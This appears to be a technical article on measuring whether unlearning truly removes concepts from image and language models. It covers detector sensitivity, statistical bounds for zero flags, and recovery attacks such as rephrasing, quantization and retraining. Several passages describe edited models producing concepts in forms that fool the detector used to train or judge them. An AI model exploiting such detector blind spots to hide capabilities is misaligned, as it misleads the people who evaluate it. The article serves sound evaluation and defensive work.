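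Recovery attacks and relearning test an edited model in roughly the way that stopping treatment tests whether a child still has HIV. The medical result is easier to interpret in one respect, because stopping the drugs cannot give HIV to a child who no longer has it. If the virus returns, its return shows that it was there all along. Further training can give a model a capability it never had, so a capability that appears after relearning may not have been present in the edited model.

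## How much does it show when a classifier flags nothing?

An HIV test has a known detection limit, so a doctor who reads "undetectable" knows roughly how much virus the patient's blood could still contain. The company whose detector flagged none of 1,000 images can work out a similar limit. It must assume that the detector's error rates are fixed, although editing a model can change them, and the limit applies only to the prompts it tested.

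### From flags to prevalence

Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, the probability that an output from the test prompts really contains the concept. It differs slightly from $T_{\text{out}}$, which describes the 1,000 images that the company happened to get. $\pi$ describes what it would get on average if it ran the same prompts again and again. Write $a$ for the judge's sensitivity and $b$ for its specificity. The judge can flag an output correctly or by mistake, so the probability of a flag is

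$$q = a\pi + (1-b)(1-\pi).$$

With $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.98$ and a prevalence of 3%, we should expect about 46 flags in 1,000 outputs, 27 of them correct and 19 false alarms.

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for screening tests that runs this calculation backwards. Solving for $\pi$ and putting the observed detection rate $S$ in place of $q$ gives

$$\hat\pi = \frac{S + b - 1}{a + b - 1}.$$

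For 46 flags in 1,000, the formula correctly returns about 3%. Its denominator, Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that is as likely to flag clean outputs as bad ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that the correction becomes unstable when $J$ is small. If $J = 0.1$, one extra flag per 100 outputs raises the estimate by ten percentage points.

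When the concept is rare, false alarms are usually the bigger worry. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that violates its policies. If the true share is 0.1% and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of clean content, about half of its flags are false. Pinterest therefore tunes the model mainly to avoid false alarms, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum. For a developer checking for removal, missed cases are the bigger worry, because raising a detector's threshold removes correct flags along with false ones and so makes the test easier to pass.

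The Rogan-Gladen correction stops being useful at zero flags. With $S = 0$, the numerator is $b - 1$, which is negative unless specificity is perfect. For $b = 0.98$, the estimated prevalence is −2.3% if sensitivity is 0.9 and −11% if sensitivity is 0.2. Prevalence can't be negative, so researchers replace such estimates with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does for antibody surveys. With perfect specificity, the estimate is already zero. Sensitivity appears only in the denominator, so the final estimate is zero whether the judge catches nine nude images in ten or one in five.

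### A bound for zero flags

Instead of asking for the best estimate, we can ask how high the prevalence could be before a count of zero became surprising. False alarms only add flags, so $q$ is at least $a\pi$. The probability that the judge flags none of $n$ independent outputs is therefore at most $(1 - a\pi)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi_{\max} = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{a} \approx \frac{3}{na},$$

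because $-\ln 0.05$ is very close to 3. If the prevalence were above $3/(na)$, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a flag, so we can say with 95% confidence that it is no higher.

With $a = 1$, this is the "rule of three" from drug safety. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for trials that report no harmful events, but first tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm and how many patients they followed. In the formula, $a$ corresponds to the thoroughness of the search, and $n$, the number of outputs judged, corresponds to the number of patients.

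If the company's detector has a sensitivity of 0.9, zero flags in 1,000 images implies a prevalence of at most 0.33%. At a sensitivity of 0.2, the limit is 1.5%.

A limit of 0.33% sounds low, but consider a user who generates 1,000 images at that prevalence. The chance that at least one contains the concept is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0033)^{1000} \approx 96\%.$$

Users can look at the images themselves, so they don't depend on the detector. A user has a 95% chance of success after about $3/\pi$ attempts, which at the limit equals $na$. So the company's test cannot rule out that a user would very probably succeed with fewer images than the company generated. With a sensitivity of 0.2, that user would need about 200 attempts. To show that a user's chance of success in 1,000 attempts is below 5%, the company would need about 65,000 images without a flag at a sensitivity of 0.9, and about 290,000 at 0.2.

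The true prevalence may be zero, and the strength of the evidence for that depends on how likely a clean test would be at other prevalences. If we ignore false alarms, a count of zero is 20 times as likely from a model that never produces the concept as from one that produces it 0.33% of the time. It is only 1.3 times as likely as from a model at 0.03%, which would still give a user a 95% chance of success within 10,000 attempts. So the company has good evidence against a prevalence of 0.33% but hardly any against a prevalence a tenth as large.

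The bound also applies to an average over the test prompts. Suppose the company used 1,000 prompts, of which five produce nudity half the time and the rest never do. With a sensitivity of 0.9, each bad prompt has a 55% chance of not being flagged, and the classifier misses all five about 5% of the time. The average prevalence is only 0.25%, but a user who finds one of those five prompts will succeed after about two attempts.

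The derivation did not use specificity, but a count of zero can still cast doubt on the assumed specificity. If the detector raised false alarms on 2% of clean images, 1,000 clean images should produce about 20 flags, and the chance of getting none would be less than one in 500 million. A developer who sees none should suspect that the detector behaves differently on the edited model's images, or that part of the test was broken.

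### How much real judges miss

To use the bound, we need a figure for sensitivity. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested common judges on images from the judges' training datasets, from the LAION collection used to train Stable Diffusion, and from Stable Diffusion's own output. They paired images that contained the target concept with images that did not.

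NudeNet flagged 50% of the nude images from its own dataset, 51% of those from LAION and 57% of the generated ones. Its false alarms were rare, and the reported precision and recall imply a specificity above 99% on all three sources. Q16, another common judge of harmful images, caught only 6% of the generated nudes. Here are the sensitivities for generated images, with what each would mean for a developer who got zero flags in 1,000:

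| Judge | Concept | Sensitivity | Highest prevalence (95% confidence) | Attempts for a 95% chance at that prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Nudity | 57% | 0.53% | 570 |
| Q16 | Nudity | 6% | 5.2% | 60 |
| ResNet-50 | Church | 76% | 0.40% | 760 |
| ResNet-50 | Parachute | 70% | 0.43% | 700 |
| MultClf | Nudity | 99% | 0.30% | 990 |

Liu and colleagues trained the replacement, MultClf, themselves, partly on images from the same generator, so its score may be too high. Even if that score is accurate, switching from NudeNet to a nearly perfect judge lowers the limit by less than half, so the company would do better to generate more images.

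NudeNet missed exposed body parts even in images where the nudity was easy to recognize. Liu and colleagues picked 300 such images from each source to test whether ambiguous images explained the detector's poor results. They ran the detector and reviewed its results by hand for six kinds of exposed body part, making 1,800 checks per source. The detector missed a body part in 21% of the checks on its own dataset, 25% on LAION and 12% on generated images. It reported one that wasn't there in 0.1%, 0.1% and 0.7%, respectively. Only about 17 of its 1,057 mistakes were false detections.

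These miss rates understate the problem, because the 1,800 checks include body parts that the image did not show. The bound depends on the share of nude images in which the detector found at least one exposed part. This was 68% for its own dataset, 58% for LAION and 73% for generated images, even though the images were chosen for being obvious. The detector's sensitivity also depends on which images it is given, as shown by the gap between 57% on the larger set of generated images and 73% on the easy ones.

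*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) tested a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. It ran the chatbot through simulated conversations of five to nine customer messages each, and an automated gate decided whether each conversation passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The rule of three, without an adjustment for the gate's sensitivity, would have put the share of faulty conversations at no more than 3%. When two annotators separately labelled 80 conversations from the project, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9.

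A language-model judge also scored every conversation and detected some of these problems, but the gate did not use its quality scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no answer or broke a hard-coded rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed all 220. The scoring rubric also had no category for mistakes with the cart or with confirming an order, so the judge filed 113 of its 114 notes on such mistakes under "brand voice".

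So the sensitivity in the formula has to be that of the whole pipeline, from the model's output to the number in the report. A developer can measure it by feeding in outputs known to contain the concept and counting how many are flagged. For the defects in question, the gate's sensitivity was close to zero, so $3/(na)$ sets no limit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that reports zero can't bound the true rate without independent human data. That is slightly too strong if they mean human labels for the same batch, since a count of zero does set a limit once the sensitivity is known. But the sensitivity itself has to be measured using human labels.

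### What hand-labelled outputs add

Only labelled positives, outputs that a person has confirmed contain the concept, provide information about sensitivity, and there are often few of them. Say that the company's detector catches 18 of 20 nude images. The estimate is 0.9, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.99. To keep the total risk of error at 5%, the company can allow 2.5% for overestimating the sensitivity and 2.5% for an unlucky run without flags. The 3 in the formula then becomes 3.7, and the limit is

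$$\frac{3.7}{1000 \times 0.68} \approx 0.54\%$$

instead of 0.33%. If the detector catches 180 of 200, the limit is 0.43%. In an earlier batch of the ordering study, the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, or 22%, with an interval from 6% to 55%. If that were all anyone knew about a judge, the simple limit from 1,000 outputs could be anywhere between 0.5% and 4.8%.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, express the same uncertainty as a probability distribution. If the judge catches $r$ of $m$ labelled positives, their distribution for its sensitivity is $\text{Beta}(1 + r,\, 1 + m - r)$. They restrict the sensitivity to the middle 75% of this distribution when they estimate the prevalence. If the model has been edited successfully, a labelled sample of its outputs may contain no positives. The distribution is then $\text{Beta}(1,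 1)$, which treats every sensitivity from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The company can use positives from the original model instead, but it then has to assume that the detector works equally well on both models' images, and Fiedler shows that a judge's error rates can differ a lot between models.

Prediction-powered inference avoids this assumption by having people label a random sample from the model under test. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with Rogan-Gladen. The judge labels a large test set and people label a smaller calibration set of $m$ outputs, which the judge labels too. If $Y_j$ is the human label and $J(x_j)$ the judge's, the estimate is

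$$\hat\pi = S - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(J(x_j) - Y_j\big).$$

The second term is the judge's average error on the calibration set. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, and Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples it varies less than the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

If the judge flags nothing in either set, however, $S$ and every $J(x_j)$ are zero, and the estimate is just the average of the human labels. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen estimate, it is correct on average, but the judge contributes nothing to it. If people label 200 images and find nudity in two, the estimate is 1%, whether the judge passed 1,000 other images or a million.

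The judge's count of zero can still tighten the upper limit. Suppose that people find nothing in $m$ outputs, that they never miss the concept, and that the judge flags nothing in another $n$. The probability of both results is at most $(1-\pi)^m(1-a\pi)^n$, which gives a limit of roughly

$$\frac{3}{m + na}.$$

One output checked by a person therefore gives as much evidence as $1/a$ outputs checked by the judge. At a sensitivity of $a = 0.2$, checking 200 images by hand is equivalent to running the detector on 1,000, and doing both lowers the limit from 1.5% to 0.75%. But people also miss defects, which explained seven of the eight disagreements between the annotators in the ordering study.

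The company could also use the detector's confidence scores to choose which images to inspect. A count of flags leaves out images that score just below the threshold. Pinterest's system uses risk scores to set each item's chance of being sampled, then weights the results to correct for the unequal chances. Every item has some chance of selection, even if its score is very low. An unlearning evaluation could likewise use its judge to direct people to suspicious outputs, instead of treating the judge's labels as final.

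### One answer or many

Many evaluations of language models use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so a question gets the same answer however many times it is asked. If a forbidden word has a probability of 30% and another word has 31%, the forbidden word will never appear in the test. Users of deployed models usually get randomly sampled answers, so some of them will see it.

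Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a Llama 2 model that other researchers had edited to forget Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. The model appeared to have lost the knowledge under greedy decoding, but sampling produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10%. They compute this bound from the exact binomial distribution, and for zero leaks it reduces to the rule of three. They assume a perfect leak detector, so with a real judge one would have to divide the bound by the judge's sensitivity.

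They also tested TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. For two of the unlearning methods, sampled answers had the same average word overlap with the forgotten answer as the greedy answer did, but individual samples varied considerably. A greedy test can therefore represent a model's average answer fairly well without showing how bad its worst answer is.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the worst answer directly. Their score, leak@$k$, is the expected leakage of the most revealing answer among $k$ samples. For a yes/no judge, it is simply the probability of at least one leak. They generate $n = 200$ answers per question, and if the judge flags $c$ of them, the estimate is

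$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that include a flagged one. Two leaks in 200 make leak@128 about 87%. With no leaks in 200, the estimate is zero for every $k$, and the old problem returns. Even with a perfect judge, zero in 200 is compatible at 95% confidence with a leak rate of 1.5% and therefore with an 85% chance of a leak in 128 attempts.

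On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues used a language model that judges whether an answer implies the true one. Fully random sampling gave these scores:

| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the forget set | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
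| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 |

Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains a model to make the forgotten answers less likely. Scholten and colleagues proposed the entropy penalty to make answers to forgotten questions less varied and so prevent leaks under sampling. It worked in their experiments on another model, but here it did slightly worse than plain NPO.

The retrained model's score is the baseline for the others. It never saw the forgotten answers, yet it is scored as leaking them in 62% of cases when given 128 attempts. Some of this must be guessing, since an author's field or nationality has only so many plausible values. In another test, which asked what number would replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, one of the retrained model's 64 answers was correct (669). False alarms may also contribute, because they add up over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of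 clean answers has a 72% chance of flagging at least one in 128. Specificity therefore matters a great deal for a score based on the worst of many answers, even though it dropped out of the bound for zero flags. The evidence that NPO left something behind is the difference between its score of 0.745 and the retrained model's 0.622, which is much weaker evidence than 0.745 alone would suggest.

The results also depend on the sampling settings. The two main controls on randomness are temperature and top-p, which limits the model to its most probable tokens. At a top-p of 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly constant as the number of samples grew, even at a temperature of 1. At a top-p of 1, it rose steeply. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep top-p low, but somebody who has downloaded the weights can choose any setting.

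RULE-GradDiff has by far the lowest scores. RULE, the training method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, repeatedly samples answers from the model, uses a judge to find the ones that leak, and adds those to the forget set for the next round of training. This is a sensible way to reach answers that greedy decoding would never produce. But if the same judge selects the training examples and scores the final model, leaks that it tends to miss will remain after training and won't count in the score.

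## Can unlearning change how well the classifier works?

Papers on concept erasure usually report one flag rate for the original model and one for the edited model, and treat the difference as the effect of the edit. This assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both models' outputs. But the edit may make the concept harder or easier for the judge to detect. If it becomes harder to detect, the flag rate can fall even if the model produces the concept as often as before.

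### What unequal errors do to a comparison

Add subscripts to the earlier formula for the probability $q$ of a flag, with 0 for the original model and 1 for the edited one. If the judge has the same sensitivity $a$ and specificity $b$ on both models, subtracting one flag rate from the other gives

$$q_1 - q_0 = (a+b-1)(\pi_1-\pi_0).$$

If the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same before and after unlearning, its errors only rescale the measured effect. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the scaling factor is 0.85 (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so a true drop of 40 percentage points appears as a drop of 34. The measured change has the right sign as long as the classifier does better than chance.

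If the error rates differ, the same subtraction gives

$$q_1 - q_0 = (a_0+b_0-1)(\pi_1-\pi_0) + \underbrace{(a_1-a_0)\,\pi_1 - (b_1-b_0)(1-\pi_1)}_{\text{bias}}.$$

Schultzberg derives this result and gives the example of a customer support agent whose replies a judge marks as correct or incorrect. A change to the agent raises the true share of correct replies by 2.0 points, to 65%. The judge has the error rates above for the old version but is three points less sensitive to correct replies from the new one. The real gain adds 0.85 × 2.0 = 1.7 points to the measured effect and the bias adds −0.03 × 65 = −1.95, so the measured effect is a loss of 0.25 points.

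Testing more outputs reduces random error but does not reduce the bias. In a variant with a true gain of 1.6 points, Schultzberg finds that testing 1,000 tasks per version gives the wrong sign 58% of the time. The same calculation gives about 76% for 10,000 tasks and about 99% for 100,000.

Now apply the formula to removal. Suppose that the company's generator puts nudity in 40% of its images on the test prompts, both before and after the edit. The detector's specificity stays at 0.95, but its sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.30. The flag rates are

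$$q_0 = 0.90 \times 0.40 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 39\%, \qquad q_1 = 0.30 \times 0.40 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 15\%.$$

The detector's flag rate falls by 24 points even though the edit removed nothing. It would have fallen to 17.5% even if the edit had raised the prevalence to 50%.

Correcting for the detector's known errors does not help if the company measured them on the original model. The Rogan-Gladen formula would turn 15% into an estimated prevalence of 12%. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 14% with 1,000 images and from 11.5% to 12% with 100,000, both far below 40%.

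The formula multiplies the change in sensitivity by $\pi_1$, the prevalence that remains after the edit, so a detector that now misses the concept causes the most error when the removal has failed. It multiplies the change in specificity by $1-\pi_1$, so new false alarms cause the most error when the removal has worked.

### How an edit can hide a concept from a detector

Sensitivity is an average over all the images that contain the concept, so a change in the mix of images can lower it even if the detector performs the same on each kind. Suppose the detector catches 95% of obvious nudes but only 20% of those that are cropped, half covered or drawn in an unusual style. If 93% of the original model's nudes are obvious but only 13% of the edited model's are, sensitivity falls from about 0.90 to about 0.30. Prentice's example of breast cancer screening involved the same problem.

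An edit that turns obvious nudes into partial ones achieves something, and might satisfy some developers. But they would have to decide before the test whether partial nudity counts, and apply the same definition to both models. For this reason, *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to sort images into four groups: those that show the unsafe concept fully, those that show it partially, those that are safe, and those that are irrelevant to the prompt. A yes/no detector has to classify partial cases as either showing the concept or not.

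The edited model's images may also look unlike anything in the detector's training data. George and colleagues avoid using standard classifiers to score accuracy because those classifiers learned from photographs and do worse on generated images, which can have oddly smooth backgrounds or lighting. They found that the classifiers labelled images from the original Stable Diffusion inconsistently and often wrongly. A classifier for artistic styles had a similar problem. Its "Van Gogh" training images differ from the real paintings in palette and brushwork, and it did not generalize well to images that resembled the paintings. These errors bias a before-and-after comparison only if the edit changes how common they are.

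There is evidence that this happens in Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*. They applied several erasure methods to SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator, and judged the same images in two ways. One judge was a classifier that Liu and colleagues had trained for this purpose. The other was CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. It counted an image as a parachute if the image matched the word "parachute" better than a neutral text. These are the shares of images in which each judge found a parachute, when the generator took four steps per image:

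| Model | Trained classifier | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 93% |
| Edited with ESD | 17% | 68% |
| Edited with UCE | 64% | 87% |
| Edited with SAEUron | 82% | 75% |

The judges nearly agree on the original model but differ by 51 points on the model edited with ESD. Fixed error rates could explain that gap, because CLIP's test is crude and might raise false alarms on most images without a parachute. But if both judges had fixed error rates and were better than chance, both flag rates would rise with the true prevalence, so the judges would rank any two models in the same order. They rank UCE and SAEUron in opposite orders, by margins too large for sampling noise. At least one judge's error rates must therefore differ between edited models.

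The table does not show which judge is wrong, but Xiahou and colleagues distrust the classifier's verdict on ESD. They looked at the images, found them dense, abstract and cartoonish, and concluded that a high forgetting score need not mean faithful removal. They also print images that got similar classifier scores but show the concept to different degrees. These are illustrations rather than a survey of viewers, so they show that such cases occur but not how common they are.

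For text, Schultzberg mentions self-preference, the tendency of language model judges to favor their own writing. An edit that changes a model's style could therefore change the grades it receives without changing its capabilities.

### Judges that took part in the training

A classifier is especially likely to become less sensitive if the developer used it to train the model to unlearn the concept. A model rewarded for images the classifier doesn't flag can learn to stop producing the concept, or to produce it in forms the classifier misses. Both reduce the number of images flagged, so the classifier's score doesn't show which happened.

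An unlearning method can train against the same classifier that is later used to evaluate it. TILDE, the method that George and colleagues propose, makes an image less likely if CLIP scores it above a threshold for resemblance to the unwanted concept. The same CLIP model later measures how well the edited model's images match their prompts. George and colleagues reused it so that training and evaluation would be on the same scale. This does not compromise their main result on forgetting, which comes from a separate vision-language model that detects whether the concept is present. Had they used CLIP to measure forgetting too, a low score would have shown mainly that the training had reached its objective.

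In other cases the detector only helps to prepare the data. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator on pairs of images, one with the concept and one edited to remove it. For nudity, NudeNet's detections determine where to add clothes. For the singer Taylor Swift, a celebrity detector locates the face, and a local image editor replaces it with an invented one. The detector then checks all 300 candidate replacements, and Swift is not among its top 20 guesses for any of them. The same detector also scores the finished model, so any pictures of Swift that it fails to recognize could pass both the check on the training data and the final test.

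A developer can introduce this bias without training on the judge. Suppose it tries 20 settings of an erasure method, all of which leave the concept in 40% of images but change the images' appearance in different ways. If it keeps the setting with the fewest flagged images, it will tend to choose one for which the detector is least sensitive. Xiahou and colleagues choose how strongly to suppress each concept partly by the trained classifier's forgetting score, which is also their main measure of success. They also report CLIP results, which offer some protection because CLIP may detect the concept in images where the classifier misses it.

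*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, a 2018 paper by Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg, provides a clear precedent. They trained a neural network to turn tweets into lists of numbers that would be useful for a task such as predicting sentiment without revealing an attribute of the author such as race, gender or age. At the same time, a second network, the adversary, was trained to predict the attribute from those numbers, and the first network was trained to make it fail. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance, which suggested that the attribute had been removed. But when Elazar and Goldberg froze the first network and trained a new classifier on its output, the new classifier predicted the attribute with accuracy well above chance.

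So the first network had learned to defeat one particular adversary, but another classifier could still learn to extract the information. Larger adversaries and groups of adversaries reduced the problem without solving it. The analogy with an image detector is imperfect because the new classifier examined internal numbers rather than finished outputs, and it was trained on labelled examples from the altered network. A detector that a developer downloads usually hasn't been trained on an edited model's outputs, so it is less likely to detect a concept in an unfamiliar form.

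### When the outputs really lack the concept

A model so badly damaged that it produces meaningless noise can also pass a detector's test. Kil and colleagues report that NudeNet and Q16 often classify noise from a collapsed model as safe. For nudity, this is correct, because the noise contains none. The detector's sensitivity hasn't changed in this case, and a more sensitive detector would find nothing either.

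George and colleagues' results for a method called MACE are an extreme case. When MACE removed artistic styles, it scored a perfect 1.00 for forgetting but only 0.01 for producing unrelated content. The unedited model's accuracy was 0.89. A developer can find such damage by testing prompts unrelated to the concept, or by counting irrelevant images separately, as Kil and colleagues do. Neither check would detect the failure in the 39%-to-15% example, where the edited model might draw everything else well.

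### False alarms on an edited model

Erasure can also make a detector flag too much. Xiang and colleagues tested their edited generator against seven recovery attacks. With NudeNet as the judge, an attack that searches for adversarial prompts succeeded in 30.5% of cases (36 of 118), and one that uses no text succeeded in 19.5%. Neither attack succeeded under a stricter test of whether explicit anatomy was recognizable.

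The flagged images included male torsos, clothed people, armor, puppets and skin-like textures. Some showed a censor-style blur, which the edited model had learned to draw in place of exposed body parts. An edit could plausibly lower the classifier's specificity this way, because an ordinary generator would seldom draw such blurs.

The same comparison for other erasure methods makes it hard to explain the disagreement by a fixed false alarm rate. Under the attack that searches for prompts, the two judges reported these success rates:

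| Model | NudeNet | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 39.8% |
| ESD | 76.1% | 5.6% |
| RECE | 63.4% | 2.1% |
| STEREO | 25.4% | 0% |
| SalUn | 13.4% | 0% |
| VisualErase | 30.5% | 0% |

If the stricter test is roughly right, nearly all of NudeNet's flags in the last four rows are false alarms by that test's definition. The false alarm rate runs from 13% for SalUn to about 60% for RECE, so NudeNet's specificity varies by method. If the stricter test is wrong, it must be missing many more nudes for some methods than for others. Either way, at least one judge's error rates depend on the unlearning method, so ranking these methods by NudeNet alone would be risky.

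The stricter test combines two questions to a vision-language model with NudeNet's confidence score. Xiang and colleagues set its thresholds using 83 labelled images, and the evaluator did not know which model or attack had produced each image. The test caught 15 of the 19 images with recognizable nudity and flagged none of the other 64. Its sensitivity was therefore 79%, but with so few positives the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 94%. The estimate may also be optimistic, because it comes from the same images used to set the thresholds.

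Even with the more pessimistic figure of 54%, finding zero successes in 118 cases limits the attack's true success rate to about 6%, far below 30.5%. So most of NudeNet's flags on this model are probably false, unless the stricter test is much less sensitive to this model's images than to the calibration images. The result also depends on the test's definition of successful suppression, which deliberately includes strong blurring.

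Other concepts also produced false alarms. The celebrity detector counted eight recoveries under three attacks on a model from which Taylor Swift had been erased. Xiang and colleagues inspected all eight and found no recognizable likeness, but they reported the detector's figures uncorrected. They also erased the concept of tench, a freshwater fish, but abandoned a detailed numerical comparison because the classifier often labelled fishing scenes, blurred objects and other fish as tench.

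Researchers have more reason to check the flags that count against their own method than the thousands of images the detector passed, so published corrections are more likely to remove false alarms than to add missed cases.

### Labels from both models

To address this, people can label outputs from both models without knowing which model produced them. The developer should draw the outputs at random from the same prompts, mix them, and write down what counts as the concept before labeling starts. Raters who know that an image comes from the edited model may lean towards judging the concept absent when they are unsure. Hiding the source helps prevent this, but raters may still guess it if the edit gives the images a distinctive look.

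The sample has to include images that the detector did not flag. In the 39%-to-15% example, with 1,000 images from each model, checking only the flagged images would make the detector look reliable, because 92% of the flags are correct for the original model and 80% for the edited one. The failure is among the unflagged images, where 40 of 610 from the original model contain nudity, compared with 280 of 850 from the edited model. An afternoon spent inspecting 50 unflagged images from each model would be enough to expose the problem, since the inspector would expect to find nudity in about three from the original and 16 from the edited model.

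With labels from both models, the developer can also estimate the detector's sensitivity and specificity separately for each. Using the edited model's own error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula returns the correct prevalence:

$$\frac{0.15 + 0.95 - 1}{0.30 + 0.95 - 1} = 40\%.$$

A developer that can't estimate the error rates precisely may still be able to put an upper bound on how much they differ between the models. Schultzberg shows that if neither sensitivity nor specificity differs by more than $d$, the bias cannot exceed $d$. If the company can show that its detector's error rates changed by no more than ten points, a fall of 24 points in the flag rate would imply a true fall of at least (24 − 10)/0.85 ≈ 16 points. If the error rates might have changed by 24 points or more, the same fall could occur with no removal at all.

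The developer also should not use the final judge to train the model, prepare its data or choose its settings. Xiang and colleagues' stricter test only partly meets this standard. When the vision-language model is only moderately confident that an image shows explicit anatomy, the image counts as nude only if NudeNet is confident too, so the test can share some of NudeNet's blind spots. Elazar and Goldberg's experiment suggests a more demanding check, training a new detector on labelled outputs from the edited model and testing it on outputs it hasn't seen. This detector could learn what the concept looks like after the edit, if people can still find enough examples to train it.

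## Do language models recover what they appeared to forget?

Even a perfect detector can assess only what the edited model writes in response to the tested prompts. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) describes an unlearning method with "near-zero semantic leakage", meaning that a language model grading the answers from 0 to 2 found almost none of the forgotten content in them. The paper also tests the method with a forget set four times larger and over four sequential rounds of unlearning. These are useful tests of whether the method still works when a developer removes more content or applies it repeatedly, but finding out what a user could recover from the model requires trying to recover it.

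### Four kinds of test

Rephrasing a question takes almost no effort, and an edited model may withhold a fact only when the question resembles those in the unlearning data. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) used 13 methods to make a model that answers questions about photographs forget three celebrities. They then tried to recover the forgotten information by rewording the questions, adding hints that did not include the name, and retraining the model. Many of the methods proved vulnerable to these attacks. If a rephrased question brings out the fact, $T_{\text{prompt}}$ is high.

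People compress many published models to run them on cheaper hardware, rounding the weights to fewer digits. This can undo unlearning. Suppose that unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.29. Both values round to 0.3, so the edit to that weight disappears. Methods that make only small changes, to protect the model's other abilities, are especially vulnerable. Rounding adds no information about the forgotten subject, so any knowledge that returns must have survived in the weights. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, mention rounding as a known way to revive forgotten knowledge, although their experiments concern further training.

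Companies routinely train downloaded models on their own documents, so further training on unrelated text can also happen without any intent to restore removed knowledge. Encyclopedia articles on random subjects contain very little specialist virology, so if a model's score on virology questions jumps after training on them, the model probably had the knowledge already.

Training on part of the forgotten material is usually a more powerful test, because it works directly against whatever the unlearning did, but it is also the hardest to interpret.

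### Recovered or taught again?

Suppose an unlearned model answers 25% of questions on a forgotten subject correctly, and 65% after further training. The training may simply have taught it the subject. In Lin and colleagues' retraining tests, for example, the original model supplies the training labels, so the labels can include names that the edited model was supposed to forget.

Write $A(M; D', k)$ for the accuracy of model $M$ after $k$ steps of training on data $D'$, and $M_{\text{ref}}$ for a model that never learned the material. The evidence that something survived unlearning is the difference

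$$A(M_Z; D', k) - A(M_{\text{ref}}; D', k),$$

and the 65% is only its first term. Researchers can measure the second term by giving a model that never learned the material the same training. Or they can design the test so that this term should stay near chance, either by training on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others, or by training on text that does not contain the answers.

Both of these designs fail if the model can deduce the test answers from its training data. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) studies this kind of inference with invented family relationships. If a model has forgotten who Carl's mother is but still knows that Carl and Bob are full brothers and that Ann is Bob's mother, it can deduce the missing fact, and in a relearning test this would look like recovery. The paper found that current methods could not remove even one fact thoroughly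 enough to prevent such deduction without harming the model's general usefulness.

### Testing on facts left out of the training

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, a model that had really lost this fact should come out of unlearning with the same weights, apart from the randomness of training. With $Y$ for the answer and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning, the condition is

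$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a recovery attack. They collect facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, unlearn all of them, retrain the model on four fifths and test it on the rest. The retraining may undo a general tendency to hide such facts, but it can't teach the facts that it leaves out.

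One study tested Llama 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, using 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. Three of the datasets covered material the model had learned in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, academic subjects, and WMDP questions with overlapping items removed. The study used three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which makes the forget texts less likely and the retain texts more likely. It kept only edits that reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. After retraining, every unlearned model's score on the held-out questions was at least 88% of the original model's score after the same retraining.

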